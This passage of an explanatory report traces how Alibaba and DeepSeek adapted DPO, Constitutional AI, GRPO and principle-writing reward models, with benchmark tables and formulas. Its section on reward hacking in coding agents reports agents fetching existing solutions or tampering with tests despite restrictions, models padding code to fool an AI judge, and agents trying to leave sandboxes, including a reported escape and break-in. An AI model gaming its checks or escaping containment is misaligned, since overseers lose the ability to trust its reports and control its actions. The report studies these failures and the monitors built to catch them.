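Online DPO therefore brings back the reward model that DPO was supposed to make unnecessary, along with the need to generate text during training. It still does without the value model, which predicts future reward and was one of four models that Alibaba's PPO setup had to run together in 2023. But the reward model's mistakes matter again, and picking the highest- and lowest-scored answers increases their effect, because the top-scored answer is more likely than the others to be one that the reward model overrates.

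Yang and colleagues do not give the number of preference pairs, the number of online rounds or the share of pairs that concerned safety. They also do not compare results with and without DPO. On AlignBench, the Chinese test that Zhipu used, Qwen2-72B scored 8.27 and its predecessor Qwen1.5-72B scored 7.28. We can't infer much about DPO from that gap, because Alibaba had also expanded the pretraining data from 3 trillion to 7 trillion tokens. The team credits the improvement to both the stronger base model and the changes in post-training.

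### What "constitutional feedback" kept from Anthropic

The Qwen2 report devotes one paragraph to constitutional feedback and cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper. To make the model adhere to "guidelines such as safety and values", Alibaba compiled what it calls a constitution dataset, with principles to follow and to avoid. It then instructed language models to write some answers that complied with the guidelines and others that deviated from them. Alibaba used these answers as a reference for both the fine-tuning examples and the preference pairs.

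| Step | Constitutional AI (2022) | Qwen2's constitutional feedback (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for each stage, about harm, printed in the paper | Principles to follow and to avoid, on "safety and values", unpublished |
| Source of bad answers | A helpful-only model responds to prompts meant to provoke harm | A model breaks the guidelines on instruction |
| Source of good answers | The model critiques and revises its own bad answer, four times | A model follows the guidelines on instruction |
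| Choice of the better answer | An AI judge compares two answers in the light of one principle | No judge described |
| Preference training | A reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO |

Alibaba's method would handle Anthropic's example, a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, differently. One instruction would produce a refusal and another would produce the hacking advice, and the two answers would immediately form a pair. Presumably nobody has to judge which answer is better, because the instructions already determine this.

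Alibaba's method is cheaper and avoids the errors of an AI judge. Dropping the critique probably did little harm, since Anthropic found that it hardly mattered in large models. The way Alibaba produced the bad answers is more worrying, because a model that tries to break a rule may write something cartoonishly evil, and a model in training can learn to avoid that without learning to avoid the subtler mistakes it would make by itself. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic generated their comparison answers with the same model they then trained, because they suspected this gives better results. Qwen2's online stage may partly make up for the weakness in Alibaba's bad answers, but only if its reward model is good at recognising harm, and the team published no accuracy figures for that model.

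Alibaba's larger departure from Anthropic's method was to keep its principles private. Transparency was one of Anthropic's stated reasons for the method. Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, but anyone can read a short list of rules. They add that a developer always chooses some set of principles, even if they "remain hidden or implicit". Alibaba kept the method's efficiency but gave up this transparency, so outsiders can't tell from its report whether "values" means honesty and kindness or Chinese content rules.

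Alibaba describes using a shortened variant of Constitutional AI to train Qwen2, which is a stronger case of borrowing than Zhipu's citation of the same paper. But there is no ablation to show whether the method changed Qwen2's behaviour.

### An optimizer against the alignment tax

Alibaba's own contribution, an optimizer for preference training, is better documented. An optimizer is the rule that turns each training signal into a change in the model's parameters. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this one to replace AdamW, the usual choice, and the Qwen team used it for Qwen2.

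The idea came from model merging, in which developers combine the parameters of two models trained from the same base. When Lu and colleagues merged a preference-trained model with the fine-tuned model it came from, the merged model regained general skills but lost much of the gain in human preference. They reasoned that merging a little at every training step might produce a model better than either of the two, while a single merge at the end could only be a compromise between them.

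In the simpler of their two versions, each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,F(\theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current parameters and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that AdamW would make. The last bracket is the change that fine-tuning made to the pretrained model's parameters. The function $F$ randomly sets most of the values to zero, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the pull towards fine-tuning.

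For example, fine-tuning might have raised one of the parameters that remain after this random removal by 0.1, and AdamW's next update might lower it by 0.0000007. With $\alpha$ at 0.0000005, the optimizer adds back 0.00000005, so the parameter falls by only 0.00000065. Each addition is tiny, but it is always in the direction of the skills learned in fine-tuning. This method acts directly on the parameters, while the drift penalty in RLHF acts on the probabilities of the model's answers, and developers can use both together.

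The researchers ran DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had ranked. They tested the resulting models on 12 benchmarks in seven categories, including mathematics, code and reading. They also tested them on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge grades open-ended answers. The cells below give the scores after fine-tuning, ordinary DPO, and DPO with online merging.

| Model | Average of seven categories | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
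|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 41.8 / 41.8 / 42.3 | 4.37 / 4.59 / 4.83 | 3.99 / 4.79 / 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 57.3 / 58.4 / 59.5 | 6.97 / 7.18 / 7.30 | 10.71 / 11.66 / 11.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.7 / 58.0 / 59.3 | 7.97 / 8.04 / 8.23 | 22.92 / 24.10 / 25.67 |

The online merging optimizer beat AdamW in all nine comparisons. Each pair of runs used the same data, so this is a measured effect, though a small one. The table gives little support for a general alignment tax, since ordinary DPO did not lower the overall average of any of the three models. Scores fell only in particular categories. For example, the 1.8B model dropped from 70.8 to 67.5 on agent tasks, and online merging lowered that score by a further 1.7 points. About 70% of online merging's gain over AdamW on the Llama model came from one category, code-switching, which concerns unwanted jumps between languages.

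The result also depends on the settings. With IPO, a variant of DPO, the optimizer lowered the average score from 58.1 to 57.0. The optimizer also needs extra memory to store the fine-tuning differences, and Lu and colleagues warn that a large $\alpha$ makes training unstable. They did not test models above 8 billion parameters, and none of their benchmarks covers safety. The pull towards fine-tuning might preserve refusals or bad habits that the model learned there.

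### Qwen2's safety test

Yang and colleagues evaluated the safety of the finished model. They collected prompts "prone to jail-breaking" (likely to get around a model's safety training) on four topics and in several languages, and checked whether each model refused. The figures are percentages of harmful answers, so lower is better.

| Topic | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
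| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |

The team concludes that Qwen2 performs better than GPT-4, but the evidence is thin, and it is safer to read the result as a tie. The gaps between the two models are all below one percentage point. In a category with 500 prompts, a gap of 0.9 points would amount to four or five answers. The team does not report the number of prompts or any margin of error, name the languages, or explain who judged the answers.

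Qwen2 is clearly ahead of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Meta's Llama-3-70B would have been a more informative comparison. The report lists it next to Qwen2 in its main capability tables, but not here.

These results measure refusal of prohibited content. The team counted refusals as safe and reported no test of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have received the best possible score, zero. None of the four topics is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks, although some such requests may fall under illegal behaviour. The test covers only the finished model, so it cannot show whether constitutional feedback, the safety examples in fine-tuning or something else produced the refusals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has a lot of room to improve, especially on pornography.

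### From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3

With Qwen2.5, in December 2024, Alibaba began using DPO to teach skills. Stanford had developed the method for learning human preferences, but Alibaba applied it to mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning because reward models are bad at judging answers in these areas. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the team built about 150,000 pairs, using answers that passed its quality checks as the preferred ones and answers that failed as the rejected ones. It trained the model on each pair once, again with the Online Merging Optimizer.

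The team moved harmlessness training to the online stage, where it replaced DPO with DeepSeek's GRPO. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt. The team trained first on prompts whose answers got widely differing scores, which makes sense because under GRPO the model learns nothing from eight answers with the same score.

The reward model for this stage learned from comparisons that people and software made using six written criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and "debiasing". Under the harmlessness criterion, the model should avoid content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour. The debiasing criterion covers gender, race, nationality and politics. This is principle-based training in the broad sense. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* no longer mentions constitutional feedback in its chapter on post-training, but it is more open about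 its principles than its predecessor because it summarises each criterion. As at Zhipu, the reward model combines all the criteria into one number, so readers cannot tell how often helpfulness outweighed harmlessness.

Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025, continued in this direction. Its larger models learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A later, general stage combined fixed rules, AI grading and a reward model trained on human preferences. Zhipu used a similar mixture for GLM-4.5 a few months later.

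### Qwen3Guard and Oyster

Alibaba now does some of its safety work with models separate from its main assistants. Qwen3Guard, from September 2025, is a set of models that classify prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. The controversial label covers material that reasonable policies treat differently, so a strict operator can block it and a lenient one can allow it. The content categories include violence, self-harm and politically sensitive topics. One version classifies a whole text, and another checks an answer as the assistant writes it.

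Such a filter can make a service safer without changing the assistant, so it has limited value as evidence about alignment methods. Anyone who downloads a Qwen model can also run it without the filter. A developer can use the filter's outputs as a reward in training, but must also reward helpfulness, or the assistant will learn to refuse everything.

Alibaba's Oyster model, also from 2025, is meant to do more than refuse dangerous requests. Some users ask about something dangerous because they are in distress, and a flat refusal would leave them without help, so the developers trained Oyster to steer them towards something safe and useful. Anthropic had a similar aim with Constitutional AI, where Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that is never evasive and always explains its objections. However, Oyster is a separate research model, and good results from it would not show that the Qwen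 assistants behave the same way.

### Reward hacking in coding agents

By 2026 the Qwen team's post-training work focused mainly on agents that write software. Its June paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), deals with reward hacking, which Western safety researchers had been writing about for years. The team argues that a test suite or grading rubric only approximates what the user wants, and that a model under training learns to exploit the difference. It calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence" of training a model for long enough against a flawed measure, so no single fix will end it. The team proposes to keep rebuilding the checks as the model improves.

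The team's main experiment used real software bugs from GitHub. The agent got the code as it was before the fix, and its reward depended on whether its fix passed the tests. It could also pass by finding the original fix online or tampering with the tests. Alibaba had deleted later changes from the code's history and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. Even so, the agent fetched material from the existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. It solved 72% of the tasks in those attempts, against 60% overall, so training on the test results alone would have rewarded looking up the solution.

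The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits, and lowers the reward when it detects a known form of cheating. An AI reviewer regularly checks new attempts for tricks the monitor does not yet cover. The team credits earlier work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI for this kind of monitoring. The figures below are averages over three versions of the SWE-bench programming test.

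| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without detected cheating | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with detected cheating | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two and is what an ordinary benchmark would report. By that measure, the monitor made the model worse, but it made the model much better at solving problems honestly. Here a safety technique is hard to tell apart from a capability gain, because a programmer has no use for an agent that looks up the answer key.

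The same monitor penalized cheating during training and measured it afterwards, so a model that had learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses would score just as well. By the paper's own argument, models should be expected to learn to do this eventually. A separate check by people or a different monitor would have made the result more convincing.

The rest of *The Verification Horizon* describes uses of written principles and human feedback that differ greatly from the original ones. To grade web pages, an AI judge uses a checklist that averages 26 items and covers things such as function, content and layout. When the judge saw only code and screenshots, models learned to write ever longer code to get higher scores, so the team built a judge that clicks through the page in a browser.

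Alibaba now gets human feedback from its own senior engineers as they work with a coding assistant. If an engineer writes "no, revert it", a Qwen model marks the assistant's previous turn as bad and records whether the complaint was fair. Excluding opening requests, about 20% of the engineers' messages were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied users mostly moved on to the next task. The team trained on these signals with several methods, including a version of KTO, which is related to DPO but learns from single good or bad examples instead of pairs. It reports gains on five internal benchmarks, including one of 13.3 percentage points. The team avoided training a reward model on the engineers' reactions because it expected a stronger model to exploit the reward model.

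These experiments all measure software quality, but reward hacking is also a question of control. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in his newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that OpenAI named it as a main cause of its agents' escape from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and their break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. He also reports that Alibaba published a test in late September comparing its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox in search of answers, but Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers did not measure whether any attempt succeeded.

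## How DeepSeek used DPO and Constitutional AI

In January 2024 DeepSeek published a report on its first general-purpose language models, the larger of which had 67 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the chat versions with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO. According to the report, DPO improved open-ended answers but made little difference on standard benchmarks. The report also included a safety evaluation, but a good score for a finished model would not show that DPO had made it safer.

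DeepSeek soon replaced DPO with GRPO in its main models, including DeepSeek-V2, from the same year, and DeepSeek-V3, released that December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) cites neither the DPO paper nor InstructGPT, although the model's training still follows the outline of RLHF. The report does cite Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper, and DeepSeek states that it used the method.

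### Rewards for questions without an answer key

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours in its official training run, or 0.2%. This cost about $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, not counting earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek prepared 1.5 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. For mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, it used an internal version of its R1 reasoning model. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, the older DeepSeek-V2.5 generated the answers and human annotators checked them.

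In the reinforcement learning stage, the method of reward depended on whether a program could check the model's answer. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its result in a box so that a program could compare it with the correct one, and for coding problems, its code had to pass tests. DeepSeek used such rules wherever it could because they are hard to exploit, but they cannot grade a short story, for example. For broader cases like this, DeepSeek writes that it employed "the constitutional AI approach", with V3's votes on answers as feedback. Adding written principles to the model's input steers the training in the direction they describe.

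Suppose a user wants a toast for a retiring colleague, and V3 writes two. V3 is then given both toasts and a principle, perhaps that specific praise is better than generic praise, and judges which toast is better. It does this six times, and its judgements can differ because it picks its words partly at random. If five of the six judgements are for the toast that mentions the colleague's puns, that toast gets the higher reward, and training makes similar toasts more likely.

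DeepSeek doesn't explain how it turned votes into rewards. Its report also describes a separate reward model, trained from a fine-tuned version of V3, that scores creative writing. DeepSeek may have used the votes to train this model or used them directly as rewards. The reward model was also trained on the written reasoning leading to each score, which DeepSeek says helps against reward hacking.

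Bai and colleagues had already combined several judgements in Anthropic's paper. They had a model reason in writing before it chose between two answers. When they sampled five chains of reasoning and averaged the resulting probabilities, the model identified the better answer slightly more often.

Anthropic, however, used AI feedback for labels about harm, while DeepSeek used it to judge the quality of open-ended answers, a task Anthropic had mostly left to people. DeepSeek claims that this improved performance in "subjective evaluations", and describes the self-improvement of language models as its longer-term aim. It lists coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering among the sources of its reinforcement learning prompts, but does not mention harmful requests.

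DeepSeek published none of its principles, so some of them may have concerned harm or Chinese content rules. But its description does not give safety as the purpose, whereas Alibaba had named safety as an aim of its constitutional feedback.

### V3 as a judge

A model that grades its own answers needs to judge them well. DeepSeek tested V3 on RewardBench, which measures the percentage of prompts for which a model picks the better of two answers.

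| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.4 | 79.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one judgement | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, six votes | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |

V3 scored lower than Claude with a single judgement, but higher when it took a vote over six. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DeepSeek reports no voting result for Claude, which might also have improved. On safety, Claude scored higher than V3 even when V3 used six votes.

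Voting helped only a little on the hard chat questions, raising V3's accuracy from 79.8% to 82.6%. If six independent judges were each right 80% of the time, and a coin toss settled ties, their majority would be right about 94% of the time. Most of V3's mistakes must therefore recur from one attempt to the next, so voting cannot remove them.

This matters more when a model judges its own work. If V3 overrates confident prose, all six votes will tend to share the error, and training will push the model towards confident prose that it then rates even more highly. A human labeller or a different model would be more likely to notice the error.

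### No test of the constitutional step

DeepSeek writes that the method significantly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations, but gives no figure. The closest evidence in its report comes from two tests in which GPT-4 Turbo judges open-ended answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 50.5 | 76.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 52.0 | 85.2 |
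| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 85.5 |

V3 scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval, well above V2.5's 50.5, but the two models differ in many ways. V3 has 671 billion parameters instead of 236 billion, a new base model trained on improved data, and fine-tuning examples derived from R1. Any of these could account for much of the gain.

V3's lead over Claude also differs oddly between the two columns, at 18 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.3 on Arena-Hard, which has more complex prompts. DeepSeek takes the AlpacaEval result as a sign of skill in writing and answering simple questions. Another possibility is that V3, which was trained to score well with one AI judge, learned a style that other AI judges also rate highly. AlpacaEval corrects for answer length, which removes the most obvious form of this problem, but ruling out the rest would require a test with human judges.

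DeepSeek did isolate the effect of distillation from R1, another part of its post-training. It trained one version of V2.5 on short worked solutions and another on data from the R1-based expert models it had built for V3.

| Test | Score without R1 data | Score with R1 data | Average length without | Average length with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 31.1 | 37.4 | 718 | 783 |
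| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 83.2 | 769 | 1,510 |

The experiment measured a gain in capability, but the mathematics answers also nearly doubled in length. DeepSeek says it chose V3's settings to balance accuracy against length. Because the experiment used V2.5, it doesn't show exactly how much V3 gained.

The report's other ablations test training the model to predict two tokens at once, spreading work evenly among its parts, and using low-precision arithmetic. None removes the votes or the principles. The report has no separate safety evaluation of V3, and the limitations it lists are the large amount of hardware the model needs to run and its speed in generating text. RewardBench's safety column, like Zhipu's SafetyBench scores, measures how well a model recognises a safe answer.

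DeepSeek describes how it used Constitutional AI in V3 but only asserts its effect. It could have tested that effect by running the last stage of training three times: with votes and principles, with votes alone, and with neither. Outsiders can't run this test for V3 as DeepSeek trained it. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, an outside evaluation from 2025, covers V3 but tests the released model as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Constitutional AI.

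### A judge that writes its own principles

Four months after V3, Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University described a much more developed way of judging answers by principles in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). They credit Constitutional AI with introducing principles to language models and cite Anthropic's later work on classifiers that screen content according to a constitution. But they object that hand-written constitutions are limited in scope, inflexible and potentially biased. Their judge instead writes new principles for each question.

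DeepSeek's reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes a list of principles, then critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. The principles may differ between runs, so a developer can get a better judgment by running the model many times and combining the scores. Repeated runs don't help with a standard reward model because it returns the same score each time.

The researchers first checked whether principles help a judge. They had GPT-4o write principles and score answers with them, and kept the principles that led to the correct verdict. The table shows how often two models then chose correctly on a set of difficult chat questions and a set about following instructions.

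| Judge and principles | Hard chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's own principles barely help and that good principles help a lot. The second claim is slightly overstated. The filtering relied on knowing the right verdicts, so the filtered results show what well-chosen principles could achieve, and even then GPT-4o gained less than two points. Still, the results gave them a reason to train a judge to write better principles.

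The judge is based on Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model from Google. In the first stage of training, DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote principles, critiques and scores for answers whose correct ranking was already known, and it made three attempts at each question. The researchers discarded attempts that picked the wrong answer, as well as questions that the model got right all three times, which were too easy to be useful for training. For some questions they told the model the right answer in advance, but it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

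The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. For a question with several answers, the reward is

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer labelled best gets the highest score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the label marks answer A as better and the judge gives A an 8 and B a 6, the judge receives a reward of +1. If it gives both a 7, it receives −1, because A must score higher than B. The reward does not depend directly on the principles or the critique, but training makes a principle more likely if it tends to come before a correct verdict.

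DeepSeek's method reverses the order of Constitutional AI. The labels come first, and the judge model learns to write principles that reproduce them. The labels came from DeepSeek's internal data and public preference datasets, so the judge learns to favour whatever those labels reward. A reader can inspect the reasons it gives for each verdict, which is an advantage over a bare score. But there is no short constitution to read in advance to find out what the judge will favour, and a stated principle could be a plausible justification for a choice the model would have made anyway.

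Liu and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that automatically written principles can amplify biases when the training data is toxic, and recommend keeping people involved in oversight.

The drift penalty proved important for this judge, although Anthropic's researchers had suspected it might be unnecessary in their RLHF work. Liu and colleagues tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and found 0.08 the most stable. When the penalty was too small, the judge tended to collapse on particular groups of questions, including the harmlessness questions in one benchmark.

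### Combining the verdicts

To combine several attempts, the researchers add up the scores for each answer:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ on attempt $j$, and $k$ is the number of attempts. If answer A gets 7, 5 and 8 while B gets 6, 6 and 5, A wins by 20 to 17, although B scored higher on the second attempt. The researchers shuffle the answers before each attempt so that no answer consistently benefits from coming first. They also trained a second, simpler model to estimate whether each attempt is sound, and by default they count only the half it rates highest.

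| Judge | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one attempt | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 attempts | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 attempts with filtering | 72.8 |

A 27-billion-parameter model thus scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, but it needed 32 attempts per verdict and a second model to filter them. With 32 attempts and no filtering, it also matched a 671-billion-parameter version on RewardBench, scoring 88.5 to the larger version's 88.4. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that extra attempts can substitute for size. However, the two versions also differed in training. Because of limited resources, the larger one went through only a shortened first stage and no reinforcement learning.

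This paper includes the ablation that the V3 report lacks. Writing principles raised the judge's average score by about two and a half points, from 67.5 to 69.9 with randomness removed from its answers and from 68.0 to 70.6 with eight attempts. Principles written by DeepSeek's judge also raised GPT-4o's score on the hard chat questions from 76.1 to 78.1, slightly more than the filtered principles did.

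### Recognising harm

The paper's most interesting results for safety are in a detailed table that Liu and colleagues hardly discuss. RMB, one of the four benchmarks, separately measures how well a judge picks the more helpful of two answers and the more harmless of two. All the judges below use Gemma-2-27B, and the researchers trained them on the same data as far as the formats allowed. Guessing would score about 50.

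| Judge | More helpful answer | More harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores each answer | 83.0 | 51.0 |
| Reward model that compares two answers | 83.3 | 55.5 |
| AI judge that picks the better answer in writing | 78.5 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 80.5 | 76.1 |

The two conventional reward models were the best at judging helpfulness but close to useless at recognising harm. A company that trained an assistant against one of them could get an agreeable product that was poor at identifying what to refuse. This resembles the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic found in its own reward models in 2022. The two judges that generate written explanations for their choices were far better at recognising harm and only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

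Most of the advantage probably comes from writing out the judgement rather than from the principles. Without principles, DeepSeek's judge still averaged 67.1 on RMB, 1.9 points below its normal result and 9.2 points above the reward model that scores each answer. Liu and colleagues do not report how removing the principles affected results on the harmlessness questions alone.

Skill at reasoning is also not enough to make a model a good judge of safety. On a sample of 300 RewardBench questions, R1 scored 95.6 on reasoning but only 73.3 on safety, while DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 88.0 on safety in the full test. Mathematics preference data helped with judging safety, even though it has nothing to do with harm. When the researchers removed all of it from training, the safety score of a 16-billion-parameter version fell from 84.7 to 76.9, and that of the 27-billion version from 88.0 to 85.3. They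 don't explain why, but perhaps practice in checking solutions step by step makes a model a more careful judge in general.

DeepSeek's judge chose the correct solution to checkable tasks 59.8% of the time when the researchers did not show it the right answer first, compared with 66.7% for the reward model that scores each answer. In one of their examples, the judge failed because it could not verify a claim about current data, and it may also have weighted its principles wrongly.

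More importantly, these tests evaluated a judge, not an assistant, and Liu and colleagues did not train a chatbot with DeepSeek-GRM. They write that it is too slow for large-scale reinforcement learning because it generates text for every verdict, and they leave that use to future work. The safety results show that such a judge could give a better training signal about harm if the developer includes harmful requests in the training and counts refusals as better answers.

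According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it trained DeepSeek-V4 with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. The survey adds that developers often document such practices only in part. DeepSeek had turned to Constitutional AI in V3 because of the same difficulty in checking answers.

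## Reinforcement learning and safety training in DeepSeek-R1 and later models

GRPO, the algorithm that Zhipu and Alibaba took from DeepSeek, is a variant of PPO that uses less compute. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and later used it to train R1. DeepSeek published two versions of its paper on that work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The January version covers training and capability. The revised version, published in *Nature* that September, adds a long safety report with some unflattering results.

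### How GRPO changes PPO

PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward an unfinished answer will earn. The gap between the actual and predicted reward, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse the answer did than expected. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. The reward is also hard to predict reliably from the early text, because it arrives only at the end and a reasoning model may correct an early mistake a thousand words later.

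GRPO drops the value model and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. Suppose the model in training writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and only the first and last are correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.5}{0.5}=+1,\qquad \frac{0-0.5}{0.5}=-1,\qquad \frac{0-0.5}{0.5}=-1,\qquad \frac{1-0.5}{0.5}=+1$$

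Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each step. For an answer with advantage $A$, it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function holds that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, there is nothing to gain from making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely, or a wrong one less than 0.8 times as likely, before the model writes a new group.

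GRPO also differs from PPO in how it applies the penalty for drifting from a reference model. In RLHF with PPO, the penalty reduces the reward at every token, so it accumulates and may discourage long answers. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training objective. DeepSeek also periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained, every 400 steps in one run. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed more than how far it could eventually move from its starting point.

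The main advantage of GRPO over PPO is that it needs less hardware and tuning. DeepSeek compared the two on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model. GRPO did much better when DeepSeek left one PPO setting at its usual default, but PPO nearly caught up once DeepSeek tuned that setting. A company with enough hardware and time for tuning could probably have obtained similar results with PPO.

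However, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO converges to a different policy from the one RLHF is designed to produce. One reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which removes their scale. In a group of two, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 produce advantages of +1 and −1, but so do scores of 0.51 and 0.49. This does no harm when a program marks answers right or wrong, but when a reward model trained on preferences scores them, a trivial difference in score can change the model as much as a large one.

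### From DeepSeekMath to R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers to each. The resulting model solved 88.2% of the school-level problems in the GSM8K test and 51.7% of the competition problems in the MATH test. It beat its fine-tuned predecessor on every reported benchmark, including ones unlike its training questions. As in RLHF, a trained reward model still supplied the rewards, but it had learned from correct and incorrect solutions rather than people's preferences.

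For R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, DeepSeek also dropped the reward model. It applied GRPO directly to the DeepSeek-V3 base model, using one rule that rewarded correct answers and working code, as in V3's training, and another that rewarded putting the reasoning between markers. DeepSeek explains that a neural reward model may be subject to reward hacking in long training runs, and that retraining it takes time and computing power.

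DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution and which researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had explored earlier. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, DeepSeek gave up on them for R1 because individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and because it concluded that using a model to check them leads to reward hacking.

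R1-Zero also skipped supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the InstructGPT recipe. DeepSeek argues that human-written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. In the January report, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The final score in the revised paper is 77.9%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

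R1-Zero's training used no human preference labels, but its algorithm draws on alignment research. PPO began as a general reinforcement learning algorithm and became a standard tool for language models through RLHF. DeepSeek cites InstructGPT when it explains how GRPO differs from PPO. RLHF therefore influenced R1-Zero's algorithm but not its reward, which determines whether a model learns to please people or to solve equations.

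DeepSeek reports that post-training R1-Zero and R1, including creating their fine-tuning data, took 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000 at its assumed rental price. That is nearly 30 times the 5,000 hours used for V3's post-training, but still small compared with V3's pretraining.

### Western researchers adopt GRPO

Researchers outside China took up GRPO soon after R1 appeared. In early 2025, Meta's SWE-RL project used it to train a model to repair software, with a simple rule that compared the model's fix to the one programmers had made. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a March 2025 survey, the model achieved the best result among medium-sized models on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, solving 41.0% of the problems.

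The US company Hugging Face added GRPO to TRL, its widely used library for training language models. When Vojnovic and Yun wrote their analysis in early 2025, TRL's default strength for the drift penalty was 0.04, the same value DeepSeek had used in *DeepSeekMath*.

*Reasoning Curriculum* (October 2025) describes GRPO as popular because of its efficiency and R1's success. The researchers used DAPO, a variant from the Chinese company ByteDance that leaves out any group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. They also removed the drift penalty to encourage exploration. Methods had thus passed from OpenAI to DeepSeek and back to American developers within about three years of the InstructGPT paper.

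In these examples, Western developers describe using GRPO, which shows that they found it practical. The examples don't show how much worse their models would have been with well-tuned PPO.

### Two kinds of reward in R1

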